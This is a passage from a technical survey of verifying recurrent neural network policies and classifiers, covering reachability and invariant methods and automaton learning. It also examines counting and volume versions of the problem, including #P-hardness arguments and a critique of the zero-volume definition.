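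Splitting helps less as sequences get longer. Lin and Hong tested tanh networks with 64 hidden neurons on 50 CIFAR-10 images cut into sequences. They raised ε in steps of 0.001 until the plain bounds failed, then tried splitting at that radius. Splitting verified 30 of the 50 images with 8 time steps, 15 with 12, 11 with 24 and 4 with 32. For these images, the verified radius may have grown by no more than 0.001. The tool also limits the number of splits, since each one can double the remaining work.

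### Exact methods and the number of cases

An exact method has to follow every bend of the ReLU. If the next step in the first example computes ReLU(h_1 − 0.5), the segment folds at its midpoint, because the ReLU maps the half with h_1 below 0.5 to zero but not the other half. The method then has two pieces to follow, and each may fold again at the following step. Exact methods therefore accumulate cases as the horizon grows, whereas over-approximation leads to larger errors.

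*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) presents RNSVerify, a tool that leaves these cases to a general-purpose solver. It takes a ReLU policy, a linear description of the policy's environment, a set of starting states and a property to check over a fixed number of steps. RNSVerify unrolls the policy into a feedforward network and gives each ReLU neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. This produces a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver either finds a run that violates the property or proves that none exists, so the method is sound and complete up to the chosen number of steps.

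Akintunde and colleagues tested it on a policy with 16 hidden neurons that should keep a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right. They asked whether the pendulum could tip more than π/70 radians (about 0.045) to the left (negative) within three steps. The solver found a run in which the pendulum starts upright and motionless, and the policy pushes it the same way at each step until it reaches −0.046 radians. The solver used a piecewise-linear approximation of the pendulum, so a result this close to the limit might not hold in the original simulator.

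The program grows faster than the horizon, from 336 constraints for one step to 6,181 for eight. These counts are for the better of two ways to unroll the network. The other way applies the input weights to all the observations at the start, which turns each pair of numbers into 16, and carries the results forward to the steps that use them. It produces 13,881 constraints for eight steps. On one eight-step question, the solver took 693 seconds with this method and 0.7 seconds with the better one, although the two unrolled networks compute the same function.

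*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) instead computes the pieces one step at a time. It represents each piece as a star set, which consists of a centre, a list of direction vectors and linear inequalities that limit how far a point may move along each direction. At each step, the algorithm multiplies every star by the recurrent weights, adds the box of possible new inputs and cuts the star in two at each unstable neuron. The inequalities preserve the link to the inputs, so when a star reaches the bad region, the algorithm can recover all the input sequences that lead there. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but with n hidden and p output neurons it can produce up to 2^(Tn+p) stars over T steps.

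The number of stars needed in practice varies widely. Tran and colleagues tested a small speaker-recognition network on 25 inputs, each a fixed vector repeated at every step. For ten of them, one star was enough at every horizon reported. Another needed 3 stars at 5 steps, 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20, and the 20-step run took 378 seconds. All four counts are Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.6 per step. At that rate, 180 steps would require about 10^37 stars.

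Tran and colleagues also offer an over-approximate version that keeps a single star instead of splitting. It encloses the graph of each unstable ReLU in a triangle, the tightest convex shape that contains it. How tightly the triangle fits depends on the bounds l and u, and computing precise bounds requires solving many linear programs. On a network with two recurrent layers of four neurons each, the version with precise bounds proved 21 of 25 inputs robust at 20 steps and took 509 seconds on average. With rough bounds, it proved 12 in 0.43 seconds.

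A more recent representation, the hybrid zonotope, stores all the pieces in one formula. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, each unstable neuron adds one two-valued variable, four continuous ones and three constraints, so the description grows only in proportion to the number of unstable neurons. But checking whether the set touches a bad region means solving another MILP, which has to deal with the separate cases again. The user can limit this work by capping the number of two-valued variables. The method then treats the neurons with the largest triangles exactly and uses triangles for the rest. It can also run backwards from a bad region to find the starting states that lead there. The paper illustrates the cap on a network with ten hidden neurons over five steps.

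### Invariants that hold at every step

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) looks for an invariant, a statement about the hidden state that is true at the start and stays true after every step, instead of following the network through time. Its example is a single neuron, h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + x_t), with h_0 = 0 and inputs between −3 and 3. The output must stay below 16 for five steps.

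A suitable invariant is that the stored value before step t is at most 3(t − 1). This is true before the first step, when the value is 0. If it is true before step t, then h_t is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it is also true before step t + 1. The output at the fifth step is therefore at most 15.

RnnVerify automates this argument for ReLU networks. It turns the stored values into ordinary inputs, adds an input for the time t, and passes the resulting feedforward network to an existing verifier. The verifier checks that the invariant still holds after one step and then that it implies the requirement. The new network has one more neuron than the original, regardless of the horizon. RnnVerify bounds each stored value between two multiples of t − 1. When a layer has several neurons, a solver must choose all the multiples together, because loosening the bound on one neuron can break the proof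 for another.

The method is sound, and its running time depends far less on the horizon than unrolling's does. On a small network with 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. On six larger networks with about 220 neurons each, RnnVerify proved robustness in 1,919 of 2,850 tests and was inconclusive in the other 931. It proved robustness less often at longer horizons, because the bounds keep rising with t even when the neurons' values don't. For a neuron that jumps to 1 at the first step and stays there, the bound must be t − 1, which after 100 steps is 100 times the neuron's actual value.

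### Inconclusive or wrong?

Jacoby and colleagues reported that RnnVerify proved their small network robust for all 25 inputs at every horizon from 2 to 20 steps. Tran and colleagues applied their exact method to the same network and found violations for 12 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps. They also reported that RnnVerify still certified all 25 when they raised the perturbation from 0.01 to 1. Their over-approximate method returned "unknown" in the cases that the exact method found non-robust, as a sound method should.

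The two papers describe different properties, which could explain the 12 violations. Jacoby and colleagues check whether the label with the second-highest score can overtake the winner, while Tran and colleagues check whether the winning label can change at all, including to a third label. Even so, certificates at a perturbation of 1 would be surprising. If both tools did check the same property, one of them was wrong. The argument behind the invariant method is valid, so a false proof would point to a mistake in the program or the query. In the original experiments, RNSVerify, which is complete, agreed with RnnVerify on the small network. Running the network on the violating sequences and comparing the scores of the original top two labels would show whether any of RnnVerify's proofs were false.

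The doubt also affects comparisons of how much each tool can prove, because a higher number of proofs is an advantage only if they are all correct. When Tran and colleagues repeated the 2,850 tests, they credited RnnVerify with 2,191 proofs, more than the original 1,919. Their own over-approximate method proved 2,463 with precise bounds and 1,978 with rough ones.

### Learning an automaton

A finite automaton is much easier to verify than an RNN, so Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, learn an automaton that imitates the network. The network must accept or reject strings over a finite alphabet, and the user supplies a second automaton that specifies which strings the network may accept.

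Dana Angluin's 1987 learning algorithm, L*, queries the network on chosen strings until it can build an automaton consistent with all the outputs. The verifier then compares this automaton with the specification. If the automaton accepts a forbidden string, the verifier runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the violation is real. Otherwise, the verifier uses the string to correct the automaton. If the automaton satisfies the specification, the verifier samples random strings, looking for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If it finds one, it uses that string to correct the automaton. If it finds none, it reports that the property holds.

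A reported violation is always real, because the procedure has checked it on the network itself. "Satisfied" means that, with confidence 1 − γ, a random string breaks the specification with probability below ε. By default, the letters of these random strings are chosen uniformly, so the strings may look nothing like the network's inputs in practice. The procedure may also never finish, since some RNNs recognise languages that no finite automaton can.

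The paper gives the sample size for its basic random test as log(2/ε)/(2γ²), with ε and γ swapped. Hoeffding's inequality, the bound on sampling error used in the proof, gives log(2/γ)/(2ε²). The error did not affect the experiments because both parameters were 0.0005.

On 138 test cases with LSTM networks, the method found violations in 109 and took 21 seconds on average. Learning a complete automaton before checking it found violations in only 30 and took 444 seconds on average. Random testing found violations in 122 and took 92 seconds, but its violating strings averaged 111 letters, compared with 11 for the first method. The first method's automaton can also show where a violating string passes through a loop. In 81 of the 109 cases, repeating such a loop produced further violations, which suggests a systematic error in the network.

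Marzari and Marchesini describe a related approach for reinforcement-learning policies, developed by Carr and colleagues in 2021, which extracts an automaton by discretising the hidden state. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. For instance, dividing each neuron's range into ten intervals gives a trillion cells for 12 neurons.

### Histories that the environment never produces

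Even an exact method can include infeasible hidden states if it ignores the environment. Robustness tools allow any combination of inputs from the boxes X_t, including sequences in which an agent on a grid sees an obstacle on its right, stays where it is and sees a free cell there at the next step, although the obstacles never move. Star sets would give exactly the hidden states that the allowed sequences produce, but some of those states may lie outside H*.

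Akintunde and colleagues avoid this by computing each observation from the state of the environment. The hybrid-zonotope method also feeds each output back as the next input, and it keeps the constraints that link each hidden state to its input. Without those constraints, it would combine every hidden state with every input. Both approaches need a deterministic environment that linear constraints or a ReLU network can describe. POPQORN has no model of the environment, so Marzari and Marchesini had to add a separate feasibility test when they used it as a baseline for RNN-ProVe.

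Inputs that receive the same yes/no verdict can also differ greatly. At 15 steps, Tran and colleagues found violations in only 1 of 128 stars for one input and in all 377 for another, yet the verdict was "not robust" both times. These counts don't give a violation rate, because the stars differ in size and a star counts even if only a corner of it reaches the bad region. Finding the rate would require measuring the volume of the violating states.

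## What do the counting versions of the problem ask for?

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, tested three small feedforward networks against the same property and found that they violated it on 21%, 55% and 68% of the input space. A yes/no verifier returns the same answer for all three, so an engineer can't use it to pick the safest one or to check whether further training has reduced the violations.

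Training involves chance, so Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, expect a trained network to fail on some inputs. Designers usually claim only that a network works with high probability, and checking that claim requires counting the inputs on which it fails. Baluta and colleagues estimated how many slightly altered images a network misclassifies, and found that two training methods meant to make networks more robust had made them less robust. Searching for a single misclassified image would probably have succeeded for every network and so would not have revealed this.

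### Stable states of a Hopfield network

Counting problems for recurrent networks go back at least to 1989, when Floréen and Orponen, in *On the Computational Complexity of Analyzing Hopfield Nets*, studied a simple recurrent network that serves as a memory. A Hopfield network has n neurons, each with the value 1 or −1, and receives no input after the start. The weights are symmetric, so w_ij = w_ji, and no neuron feeds back into itself. An update gives neuron i the value

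sgn(Σ_j w_ij x_j − t_i)

where t_i is the neuron's threshold and sgn(z) is 1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. A state is stable if updating leaves every neuron unchanged. In a good memory, the stored patterns are stable states, and a distorted version of a pattern settles back into the original.

Two counts help to assess such a memory. With W as the matrix of weights and t as the vector of thresholds, the number of stable states is

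|{ x in {−1, 1}ⁿ : sgn(Wx − t) = x }|.

One count is the number of stable states in the network. Because it is easy to check that the stored patterns are stable, this number shows how many unwanted stable states the network has besides them. The other count is the size of a stable state's attraction domain, the number of starting states from which the network settles into it.

For example, a network might have three neurons that update simultaneously, with every weight between them equal to 1 and every threshold 0. Of its eight states, only (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) are stable. The three states with a single −1 move to (1, 1, 1) in one step, and the three with a single 1 reach it in two. The attraction domain of (1, 1, 1) therefore contains seven states, but that of (−1, −1, −1) contains only that state, so the network cannot recover this pattern if even one neuron is wrong.

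Floréen and Orponen prove that counting the stable states is #P-complete. Deciding whether a stable state exists is trivial, because a network of this kind always has one, but deciding whether there are at least three is NP-complete. *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* (2012) proves that counting the fixed points is also #P-complete when players on a graph choose their actions according to thresholds, even if the thresholds are homogeneous and the graph is bipartite.

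Counting the states that reach a given stable state in a single step is also #P-complete, even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Floréen and Orponen proved that counting the states in the full attraction domain is NP-hard, but left open whether it is #P-complete. A related measure is the attraction radius, the largest r such that the network recovers from any change to at most r neurons. In the example, the radius is 2 for (1, 1, 1) and 0 for (−1, −1, −1). *Attraction Radii in Binary Hopfield Nets Are Hard to Compute* (Floréen and Orponen, 1993) shows that the radius is NP-hard to compute and also hard to approximate.

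### Violating inputs of a feedforward network

#DNN-Verification is the problem of counting the inputs on which a feedforward network violates a property. An instance is a triple R = ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the network, P is a condition that selects the inputs under consideration, and Q is a condition on the output that defines a violation. The violating inputs form the set

Γ(R) = { x : P(x) and Q(N(x)) }

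and the required answer is its size, |Γ(R)|. Dividing this by the number of inputs that satisfy P gives the violation rate over those inputs.

If the inputs are real numbers, both sets may be infinite, so Marzari and colleagues restrict the inputs to a grid. Their example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output should never be negative. A spacing of 0.01 gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 grid points. The output is negative at 8,951 of them, a violation rate of 87.7%. To find this number, their algorithm runs an ordinary verifier twice, once to look for a violating input and once to look for a safe one. If both exist, it cuts the square in half and repeats this on each half, until every piece is entirely safe or entirely violating.

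The number of violating points depends on the grid spacing, so the count means little unless the grid is also given. Halving the spacing in two dimensions roughly quadruples the count, while the violation rate usually changes little. For one network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, Marzari and colleagues report at least 23,547 violating points at a spacing of 0.001. That is 2.35% of the 1,001² points in a grid over two inputs, but the network has five inputs. If all five ranged from 0 to 1, the same rate would give about 24 trillion violating points.

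The rate can also depend on the grid if the violating inputs form a set with no area, such as a line. Suppose a network fails only when its first input is exactly 0.5. Of the 10,201 grid points, 101 lie on that line, so the violation rate over the grid is about 1%. Shifting the grid slightly would reduce the rate to zero.

Baluta and colleagues study binarized networks, which have weights of 1 or −1 and, in their formulation, inputs made of bits, so they don't need a grid. With n input bits, dividing the number of violating inputs by 2ⁿ gives the probability of a violation if every input is equally likely.

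### Hidden states of a recurrent policy

#RNN-Verification, as Marzari and Marchesini define it, fixes the current observation and measures the hidden states that cause a violation. An instance consists of the network f, the state space H and the observation o. The required answer is Vol(Γ), where

Γ = { h in H* : f(h, o) ≤ 0 }

and Vol is ordinary volume, meaning length in one dimension, area in two and so on.

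Since they regard the exact volume as out of reach, Marzari and Marchesini also define an approximate version. Approximate #RNN-Verification adds an error tolerance ε and a confidence parameter δ to the input, both between 0 and 1. An algorithm must return an estimate V between 0 and Vol(H) such that

Pr( |V − Vol(Γ)| / Vol(H) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the estimate may be off by up to 5% of the volume of H, and by more than that in at most 1% of runs. This is an additive error. Baluta and colleagues instead require a relative error, with the estimate within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count. If the true volume is 0.1% of H, an estimate of 4% meets the additive requirement with ε = 0.05 but falls far outside the relative one.

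Marzari and Marchesini equate Vol(Γ)/Vol(H) with the probability that the policy misbehaves. Even if every point of H* were equally likely, this would be correct only if H* filled H. If H* occupied a tenth of H and a fifth of H* caused violations, the violation rate would be 20% over H* but only 2% over H. The rate over H also depends on the choice of box. Doubling the box's width in each of 12 dimensions, while enclosing the same hidden states, would divide the rate by 2¹² = 4,096.

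### Why the volume is zero

The definition has a more serious problem. Marzari and Marchesini assume finitely many observations, and their agents choose among finitely many actions. Let k be the number of possible pairs of an observation and the preceding action. If the network always starts from the same hidden state, it can reach at most kᵗ hidden states after t steps. In a 4 × 4 grid with reliable sensors, there are at most 16 observations, one for each cell, and four actions, so k is at most 64. After ten steps, the limit is 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸ hidden states.

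A finite set of points has zero volume, so Vol(Γ) is zero for every such policy, even one that runs into an obstacle after every feasible history. An algorithm that always returns V = 0, without examining the network, therefore solves the approximate problem exactly for every ε and δ. Marzari and Marchesini do not draw this conclusion.

Counting the states that a computer can represent, instead of measuring volume, hardly helps if the count is still divided by the size of H. Four 32-bit neurons can represent 2¹²⁸ states, so even 10¹⁸ feasible states would be less than one in 10²⁰ of the total, and the estimate V = 0 would still be accurate enough for any realistic ε.

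Marzari and Marchesini describe H* as a "lower-dimensional manifold" within H, roughly a curve or surface in a larger space, so its volume is also zero. In the earlier example with h_1 = x and h_2 = 1 − x, the reachable states form a line segment in a square. If a violation occurs whenever h_1 ≥ 0.75, a quarter of the segment causes violations, but that quarter has zero area.

The volume is still zero if histories can have any finite length. The reachable states can then be infinite in number, but they can still be listed one after another, and any such set has zero volume. One possible repair is to add all the limit points, which the reachable states approach without necessarily reaching them. Whether this produces a positive volume depends on the network. If a neuron starts at 0 and each bit u changes its value from p to (p + u)/2, the limit points fill the whole interval from 0 to 1. If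 the update is (p + 2u)/3 instead, they form the Cantor set, which has total length zero because it is what remains after removing the middle third of the interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever.

Fractals of this kind also occur in larger networks. Tiňo and Hammer, in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat each input symbol as a map that moves the hidden state. Suppose the network reads A different symbols in any order and each map multiplies distances by at most r < 1. The fractal dimension of the set that the hidden states approach is then at most

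log A / log(1/r).

Fractal dimension can take fractional values. The formula gives at most 1 for the update (p + u)/2 and at most log 2/log 3 ≈ 0.63 for (p + 2u)/3. If a network with five neurons reads four symbols and each step shrinks distances to a fifth or less, the dimension is at most log 4/log 5 ≈ 0.86, so the set has no volume in five dimensions. In experiments with randomly initialised networks of five neurons, Tiňo and Hammer's estimates of the dimension fell between their theoretical lower and upper bounds.

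*Analyzing Echo-state Networks Using Fractal Dimension* (Mayer and Obst, 2022) also describes hidden states that form fractals whose dimension is lower than the number of neurons. Echo-state networks keep their recurrent weights fixed during training. Training that changes those weights doesn't guarantee contraction, so the bound may fail for a trained policy. The finite-horizon argument holds regardless.

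Continuous observations can give H* a positive volume, but a few steps may not be enough. For example, a network with 12 neurons that reads one real number per step has read only 11 numbers after 11 steps. With any of the usual activation functions, its reachable states have dimension at most 11, so their volume is zero. Marzari and Marchesini's experiments use only discrete observations.

### What can replace volume

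Suppose an agent can reach a cell beside an obstacle by four routes. It takes the usual route on 97% of its arrivals and each of three detours on 1%. Each route leads to a different hidden state, and after any of the detours, the policy moves the agent into the obstacle. The violating states have zero ordinary volume, but there are at least three other ways to measure them.

The simplest is the fraction |Γ|/|H*|, where H* contains the hidden states with which the agent can arrive at this cell. Here ¾ of these states lead to a violation, and each state counts equally, however rare it is. This is useful when nobody knows how often the agent will have to take a detour. But histories can multiply with every step, so long and unlikely ones may make up most of the count. The result therefore depends on the horizon, which isn't in the definition of #RNN-Verification.

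A probability over histories takes their frequency into account:

Pr( f(h, o) ≤ 0 | the agent has arrived at this cell ).

In the example, this is 3%, the chance that an arriving agent moves into the obstacle. Computing it requires knowing how the environment behaves, including how often moves fail or sensors give wrong readings. If those conditions change, the probability can change even though the policy and the set H* stay the same. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a probability of this kind, the probability that a neural network's output is safe when its inputs follow a given distribution. Baluta and colleagues suggest extending their own method to weighted counting, where each input contributes its probability instead of 1, so that the total is a probability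 rather than a count.

One can also keep volume but replace H* with a region R that has some thickness, such as all points within a distance η of a feasible hidden state. The measure is then

Vol({ h in R : f(h, o) ≤ 0 }) / Vol(R).

In the example, R consists of four balls. If η is so small that the balls don't overlap and the policy makes the same choice throughout each ball, the result is ¾, the same as the count. If the three detour states lie close together and far from the fourth state, a larger η makes their balls almost coincide. Together they then have little more volume than one ball, so the result falls towards ½. As η shrinks, the result for the line segment approaches ¼, the share of the segment's length that causes violations.

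This measure shows how much of the space around the feasible states is unsafe, which can be useful if the list of feasible states is incomplete. But R also contains spurious states, so the result can be positive even if no feasible state causes a violation. The result also depends on η. RNN-ProVe uses a region of this general kind, which a classifier learns from recorded hidden states.

Marzari and Marchesini interpret their percentages as the likelihood of bad behaviour when the agent reaches a state "from arbitrary feasible histories". This phrase doesn't specify how likely each history is, so it could describe any of the three measures, which give 75%, 3% and about 50% in the example. All three also describe a single situation, not a whole episode. If an agent visits a cell in 1% of its episodes, at most once per episode, and has a 13% chance of moving into the obstacle there, it collides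 there in only 0.13% of episodes.

### Several agents

For a team of agents, Marzari and Marchesini give each agent i its own policy f_i, hidden state h_i and observation o_i. The yes/no version reports a violation if at least one agent has a feasible hidden state that causes one:

violation ⟺ there are an agent i and an h_i in H_i* with f_i(h_i, o_i) ≤ 0.

The counting version reports the largest volume for any single agent:

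max_i Vol(Γ_i), where Γ_i = { h_i in H_i* : f_i(h_i, o_i) ≤ 0 }.

This identifies the weakest agent, and a verifier can examine each agent separately. If the agents' networks differ in size, the verifier needs to divide each volume by Vol(H_i) before taking the maximum, because a volume in 16 dimensions is not comparable with one in 32.

However, the probability that at least one agent fails can be higher than the maximum, and it is the one that matters if a single failure is enough to cause harm. Suppose two agents each fail with probability 10%. The maximum is 10%, but if their failures are independent, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. With ten such agents, it is about 65%, while the maximum is still 10%.

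Marzari and Marchesini note that one can evaluate each agent's volume independently, but this doesn't make the agents' failures independent. Two agents in the same environment may fail for the same reason, such as arriving late at a blocked passage. If each agent fails with probability 10%, the probability that at least one fails is 10% if they always fail together and 20% if they never do, so one can't calculate it from the single-agent probabilities alone.

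In one of the paper's test environments, two agents have to push a large box together, and both must choose to push when they stand in front of it. Marzari and Marchesini report an average violation rate of about 1.2% on the smaller of two grids. If this is the failure probability of the weaker agent, the push fails between 1.2% and 2.4% of the time. Narrowing that range would require recording both agents' hidden states in the same episodes and counting how often at least one of them leads to a violation.

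## Why is the exact count or volume out of reach?

Marzari and Marchesini argue that #RNN-Verification is #P-hard because it contains #DNN-Verification as a special case, and #DNN-Verification is at least as hard as #3-SAT, the problem of counting a formula's satisfying assignments. The link to #3-SAT comes from a 2023 paper by Marzari and colleagues, whose proof works for inputs on a suitable grid but not for volumes. The special case also doesn't account for which hidden states are feasible. With some repairs to the argument, most of the conclusion still holds.

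### From satisfying assignments to violating inputs

A reduction between yes/no problems only has to preserve whether a solution exists. The simplest way to prove that counting is hard is to use a parsimonious reduction, which also preserves the number of solutions. Marzari and colleagues point out that the counting version of an NP-complete problem isn't automatically #P-complete, so they look for a parsimonious reduction.

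The proof uses the network from the 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues, which is built from a 3-SAT formula. The network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s) for each clause, where s is the sum of the clause's literals, and outputs the total. If every input is 0 or 1, the output equals the number of clauses exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. Counting the inputs that give this output therefore counts the formula's satisfying assignments, which is the #P-complete problem #3-SAT.

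The proof uses inputs of 0 or 1 "for simplicity", but its claim that a finer grid would also work is false for this network. For the single clause "x_1 or x_2 or x_3", the network outputs 1 whenever the three inputs add up to at least 1. On a grid with spacing ½, 23 of the 27 points meet this condition, although the clause has only seven satisfying assignments.

The single-margin version of the reduction solves this problem. It adds the term ½ − |r − ½| for each input r, which makes the margin zero only at the satisfying assignments, so the count is right on every grid that includes 0 and 1. A violating grid point can be checked by running the network, so the counting problem is also in #P. #DNN-Verification on a grid is therefore #P-complete, as Marzari and colleagues state.

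### From points to cubes

The extra term makes the network useless for a proof about volume, because the violating inputs become isolated points, which have zero volume however many satisfying assignments the formula has. Leaving the term out doesn't help either. If every input lies between 1/3 and 2/3, every literal is at least 1/3 and every clause sums to at least 1. The original network therefore accepts the whole cube [1/3, 2/3]ⁿ even when the formula is unsatisfiable.

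Marzari and Marchesini sketch a proof that relies on a network that is positive "if and only if x corresponds to a satisfying assignment", and they treat the volume of such inputs as equivalent to the number of satisfying assignments. If "corresponds to" means "equals", no such network exists, because a neural network computes a continuous function, so if it is positive at a point, it is also positive at all nearby points.

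A repair, which is in neither paper, is to give each assignment a cube of fixed size instead of a point. Read an input between 0 and 1/3 as false and an input between 2/3 and 1 as true. Two ReLU neurons per variable do this:

t(x) = ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(3x − 2)

This function is 0 up to x = 1/3, rises in a straight line and stays at 1 from x = 2/3. The middle third is necessary because a continuous function can't jump from 0 to 1. Writing t_i for t(x_i), the margin is

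f(x) = Σ_j ReLU(1 − s_j) + Σ_i (½ − |t_i − ½|)

where s_j is the sum of the literals in clause j, with t_i for a variable and 1 − t_i for its negation. The first sum is the number of failed clauses if every t_i is 0 or 1. The second is a penalty that is positive if any input lies strictly inside the middle third. The margin is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every input has a clear truth value and together they satisfy the formula.

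The violating set therefore consists of one cube for each satisfying assignment. Each cube has sides of length 1/3 and volume 3^(−n), and no two of them overlap, so

Vol({ x : f(x) ≤ 0 }) = (number of satisfying assignments) / 3ⁿ.

The three satisfying assignments of "x_1 or x_2" give three squares in the corners of the unit square, each with area 1/9, so the total area is 1/3. The point (0.9, 0.1) lies in one of them. At (0.4, 0.8), the first input has t = 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2 and the point doesn't count. At (0.1, 0.1), both variables are false and the failed clause adds 1 to the margin. Bollig's formula with four variables and ten satisfying assignments gives a volume of 10/81, or about 12%.

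Multiplying the exact volume by 3ⁿ gives the count, so computing the volume is #P-hard. This is true even though the volume is short to write down, as a whole number divided by 3ⁿ. Some polytopes (solids with flat faces) have volumes that take exponentially many digits to write down.

### One plane through a cube

Volume can be hard to compute even when it's trivial to decide whether a violation exists. Suppose the inputs range over the unit cube and the margin is the linear function a·x − b, with every entry of a positive. The margin is smallest at x = 0, so a violation exists exactly when b ≥ 0. Computing the volume of the violating set, however, requires measuring the part of the cube on one side of a plane.

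Dyer and Frieze proved in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron* (1988) that computing the volume of a polyhedron is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, which is #P-hard. The permanent is the determinant without the minus signs. According to *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (Gunluk, 2026), Dyer and Frieze's hardness result applies even to a cube cut by a single plane.

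There is an exact formula for this volume:

Vol = 1/(n! · a_1 ⋯ a_n) · Σ_S (−1)^|S| · ReLU(b − a(S))ⁿ

The sum runs over all subsets S of {1, …, n}, and a(S) is the sum of the entries a_i with i in S. *Volume of Hypercubes Clipped by Hyperplanes and Combinatorial Identities* (Cho and Kim, 2015) states the formula as a sum over the corners of the cube and extends it to several planes.

For x + 2y ≤ 2 in the unit square, n = 2, a = (1, 2) and b = 2, so the factor in front is 1/4. The empty set contributes 2² = 4, the set {1} contributes −1² = −1, and the other two subsets contribute nothing because their sums are at least 2. The area is therefore (4 − 1)/4 = 3/4, which is correct because the line cuts off a triangle with corners (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, ½) and area 1/4.

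The formula uses inclusion and exclusion. If x and y could be any non-negative numbers, the condition x + 2y ≤ 2 would describe a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) and an area of 1. The part with x > 1, a smaller triangle of the same shape with an area of 1/4, lies outside the square, so the formula subtracts it. In general, the formula subtracts the piece where each coordinate exceeds 1, then adds back the overlaps, which it has subtracted twice, and so on through all 2ⁿ subsets of the coordinates. With 64 inputs, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets.

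The formula also shows why a much faster method is unlikely. Suppose the entries of a are whole numbers, and let b vary between two consecutive whole numbers k and k + 1. The same subsets contribute for every such b, so the volume is a polynomial in b of degree n, and n + 1 exact volumes determine it. Apart from the factor in front, the coefficient of bⁿ is the number of even-sized subsets with a(S) ≤ k minus the number of odd-sized ones.

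Adding a number M larger than the sum of all the original entries to every a_i separates the subsets by size. A subset with s elements then has a sum between sM and (s + 1)M, so subsets of different sizes never have the same sum. For each size, one can then count the subsets whose original sum is below any given limit. Adding these counts solves the counting version of the knapsack problem, which is #P-complete.

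This argument needs entries with many digits. *An FPTAS for the Volume of a V-polytope* (2016) remarks that if the entries of a and b are bounded by a polynomial in n, a standard technique called dynamic programming computes the volume in polynomial time. The idea is to group the subsets by their sum. The signed number of subsets with each sum is a coefficient of the product

(1 − z^(a_1)) ⋯ (1 − z^(a_n)),

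which is 1 − z − z² + z³ in the example. With 64 entries of at most 100 each, no sum exceeds 6,400, so multiplying out the product takes roughly 400,000 steps instead of 2⁶⁴.

The cube construction for 3-SAT has no such shortcut, because its weights all have absolute value 1 or 3. Short weights therefore make the volume easy to compute for a single plane but not, in general, for a network with two hidden layers.

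### One recurrent step

Marzari and Marchesini get from feedforward networks to recurrent ones by setting the horizon to T = 1 and fixing the observation o. A single step is then a feedforward network with h as its input, so measuring the violating points h in the box H is an instance of the feedforward problem.

A single plane is enough for this step, so there is no need to go through 3-SAT. Let one neuron compute σ(a·h − b) and use its output as the margin. With ReLU or tanh, the output is at most zero exactly when a·h ≤ b. The problem is no easier in the worst case for the GRU, the architecture in Marzari and Marchesini's experiments. If all the GRU's weights and biases are zero, its gates equal 1/2 and its candidate state is zero, so each step halves the state. A linear output layer can then cut the box along any plane.

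However, this argument counts every point of H, whereas #RNN-Verification counts only the points of H*. Marzari and Marchesini study a setting with finitely many observations and a fixed starting state. The volume in that setting is always zero, so their theorem can't hold there unless every problem in #P is easy.

The theorem does hold if observations can be continuous, by an argument that isn't in the paper. Suppose a ReLU network has h_0 = 0, no biases, and identity matrices for W_x and W_h, and the first observation can be any point x of the unit cube. The hidden state is then h_1 = x, so every point of the cube is feasible. If the second observation is o = 0, the state stays the same, and the output layer can cut the cube along a plane. Computing Vol(Γ) is therefore #P-hard even though H* is easy to describe.

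With finitely many observations, one can count hidden states instead of measuring their volume, but counting is also #P-hard. Suppose each observation is a bit and the network has n neurons in a row. At each step, the first neuron takes the new bit, and every other neuron copies the previous value of the one before it. After n steps, the hidden state contains all n bits, so the feasible states are the 2ⁿ truth assignments. If the margin is the number of failed clauses, the violating states are the satisfying assignments.

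The share of feasible states that cause violations, |Γ|/|H*|, is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. If the bits are fair coin tosses, this share is also the probability that a random history causes a violation. These two alternatives to volume are therefore also #P-hard to compute exactly.

### When the history is forgotten

H* is simple in these examples. In the row of neurons, each hidden state records its whole input history, so finding a history that leads to it requires no search. Hidden states usually lose some of that history, and deciding whether a state is feasible then becomes a separate problem.

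Suppose a network reads the bits x_1, …, x_n followed by the bits y_1, …, y_m. At an end signal, it checks whether the bits satisfy a formula, records the result in one neuron and erases the y bits. A result of "true" counts as a violation. A hidden state with the bits x and the result "true" is feasible exactly when some choice of y makes the formula true.

Counting the violating states therefore means counting the assignments to x for which a suitable y exists, a problem known as projected model counting. For example, the formula "x_1 or y_1" has three satisfying assignments, but only two values of x_1 occur in them, so the count is two. In a #P problem, one can check in polynomial time whether a given item belongs in the count. Here, that check is an NP problem, because it requires deciding whether a suitable y exists. The class of such counting problems is called #·NP.

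The #P-hardness of #RNN-Verification is only a lower bound, since the one-step proof treats every hidden state as feasible and so avoids the search for feasible ones. In theory, this search adds limited difficulty, because Toda and Watanabe proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve any problem in #·NP with one query to a #P oracle. In practice, an exact method must still determine which hidden states are feasible and which of those cause violations.

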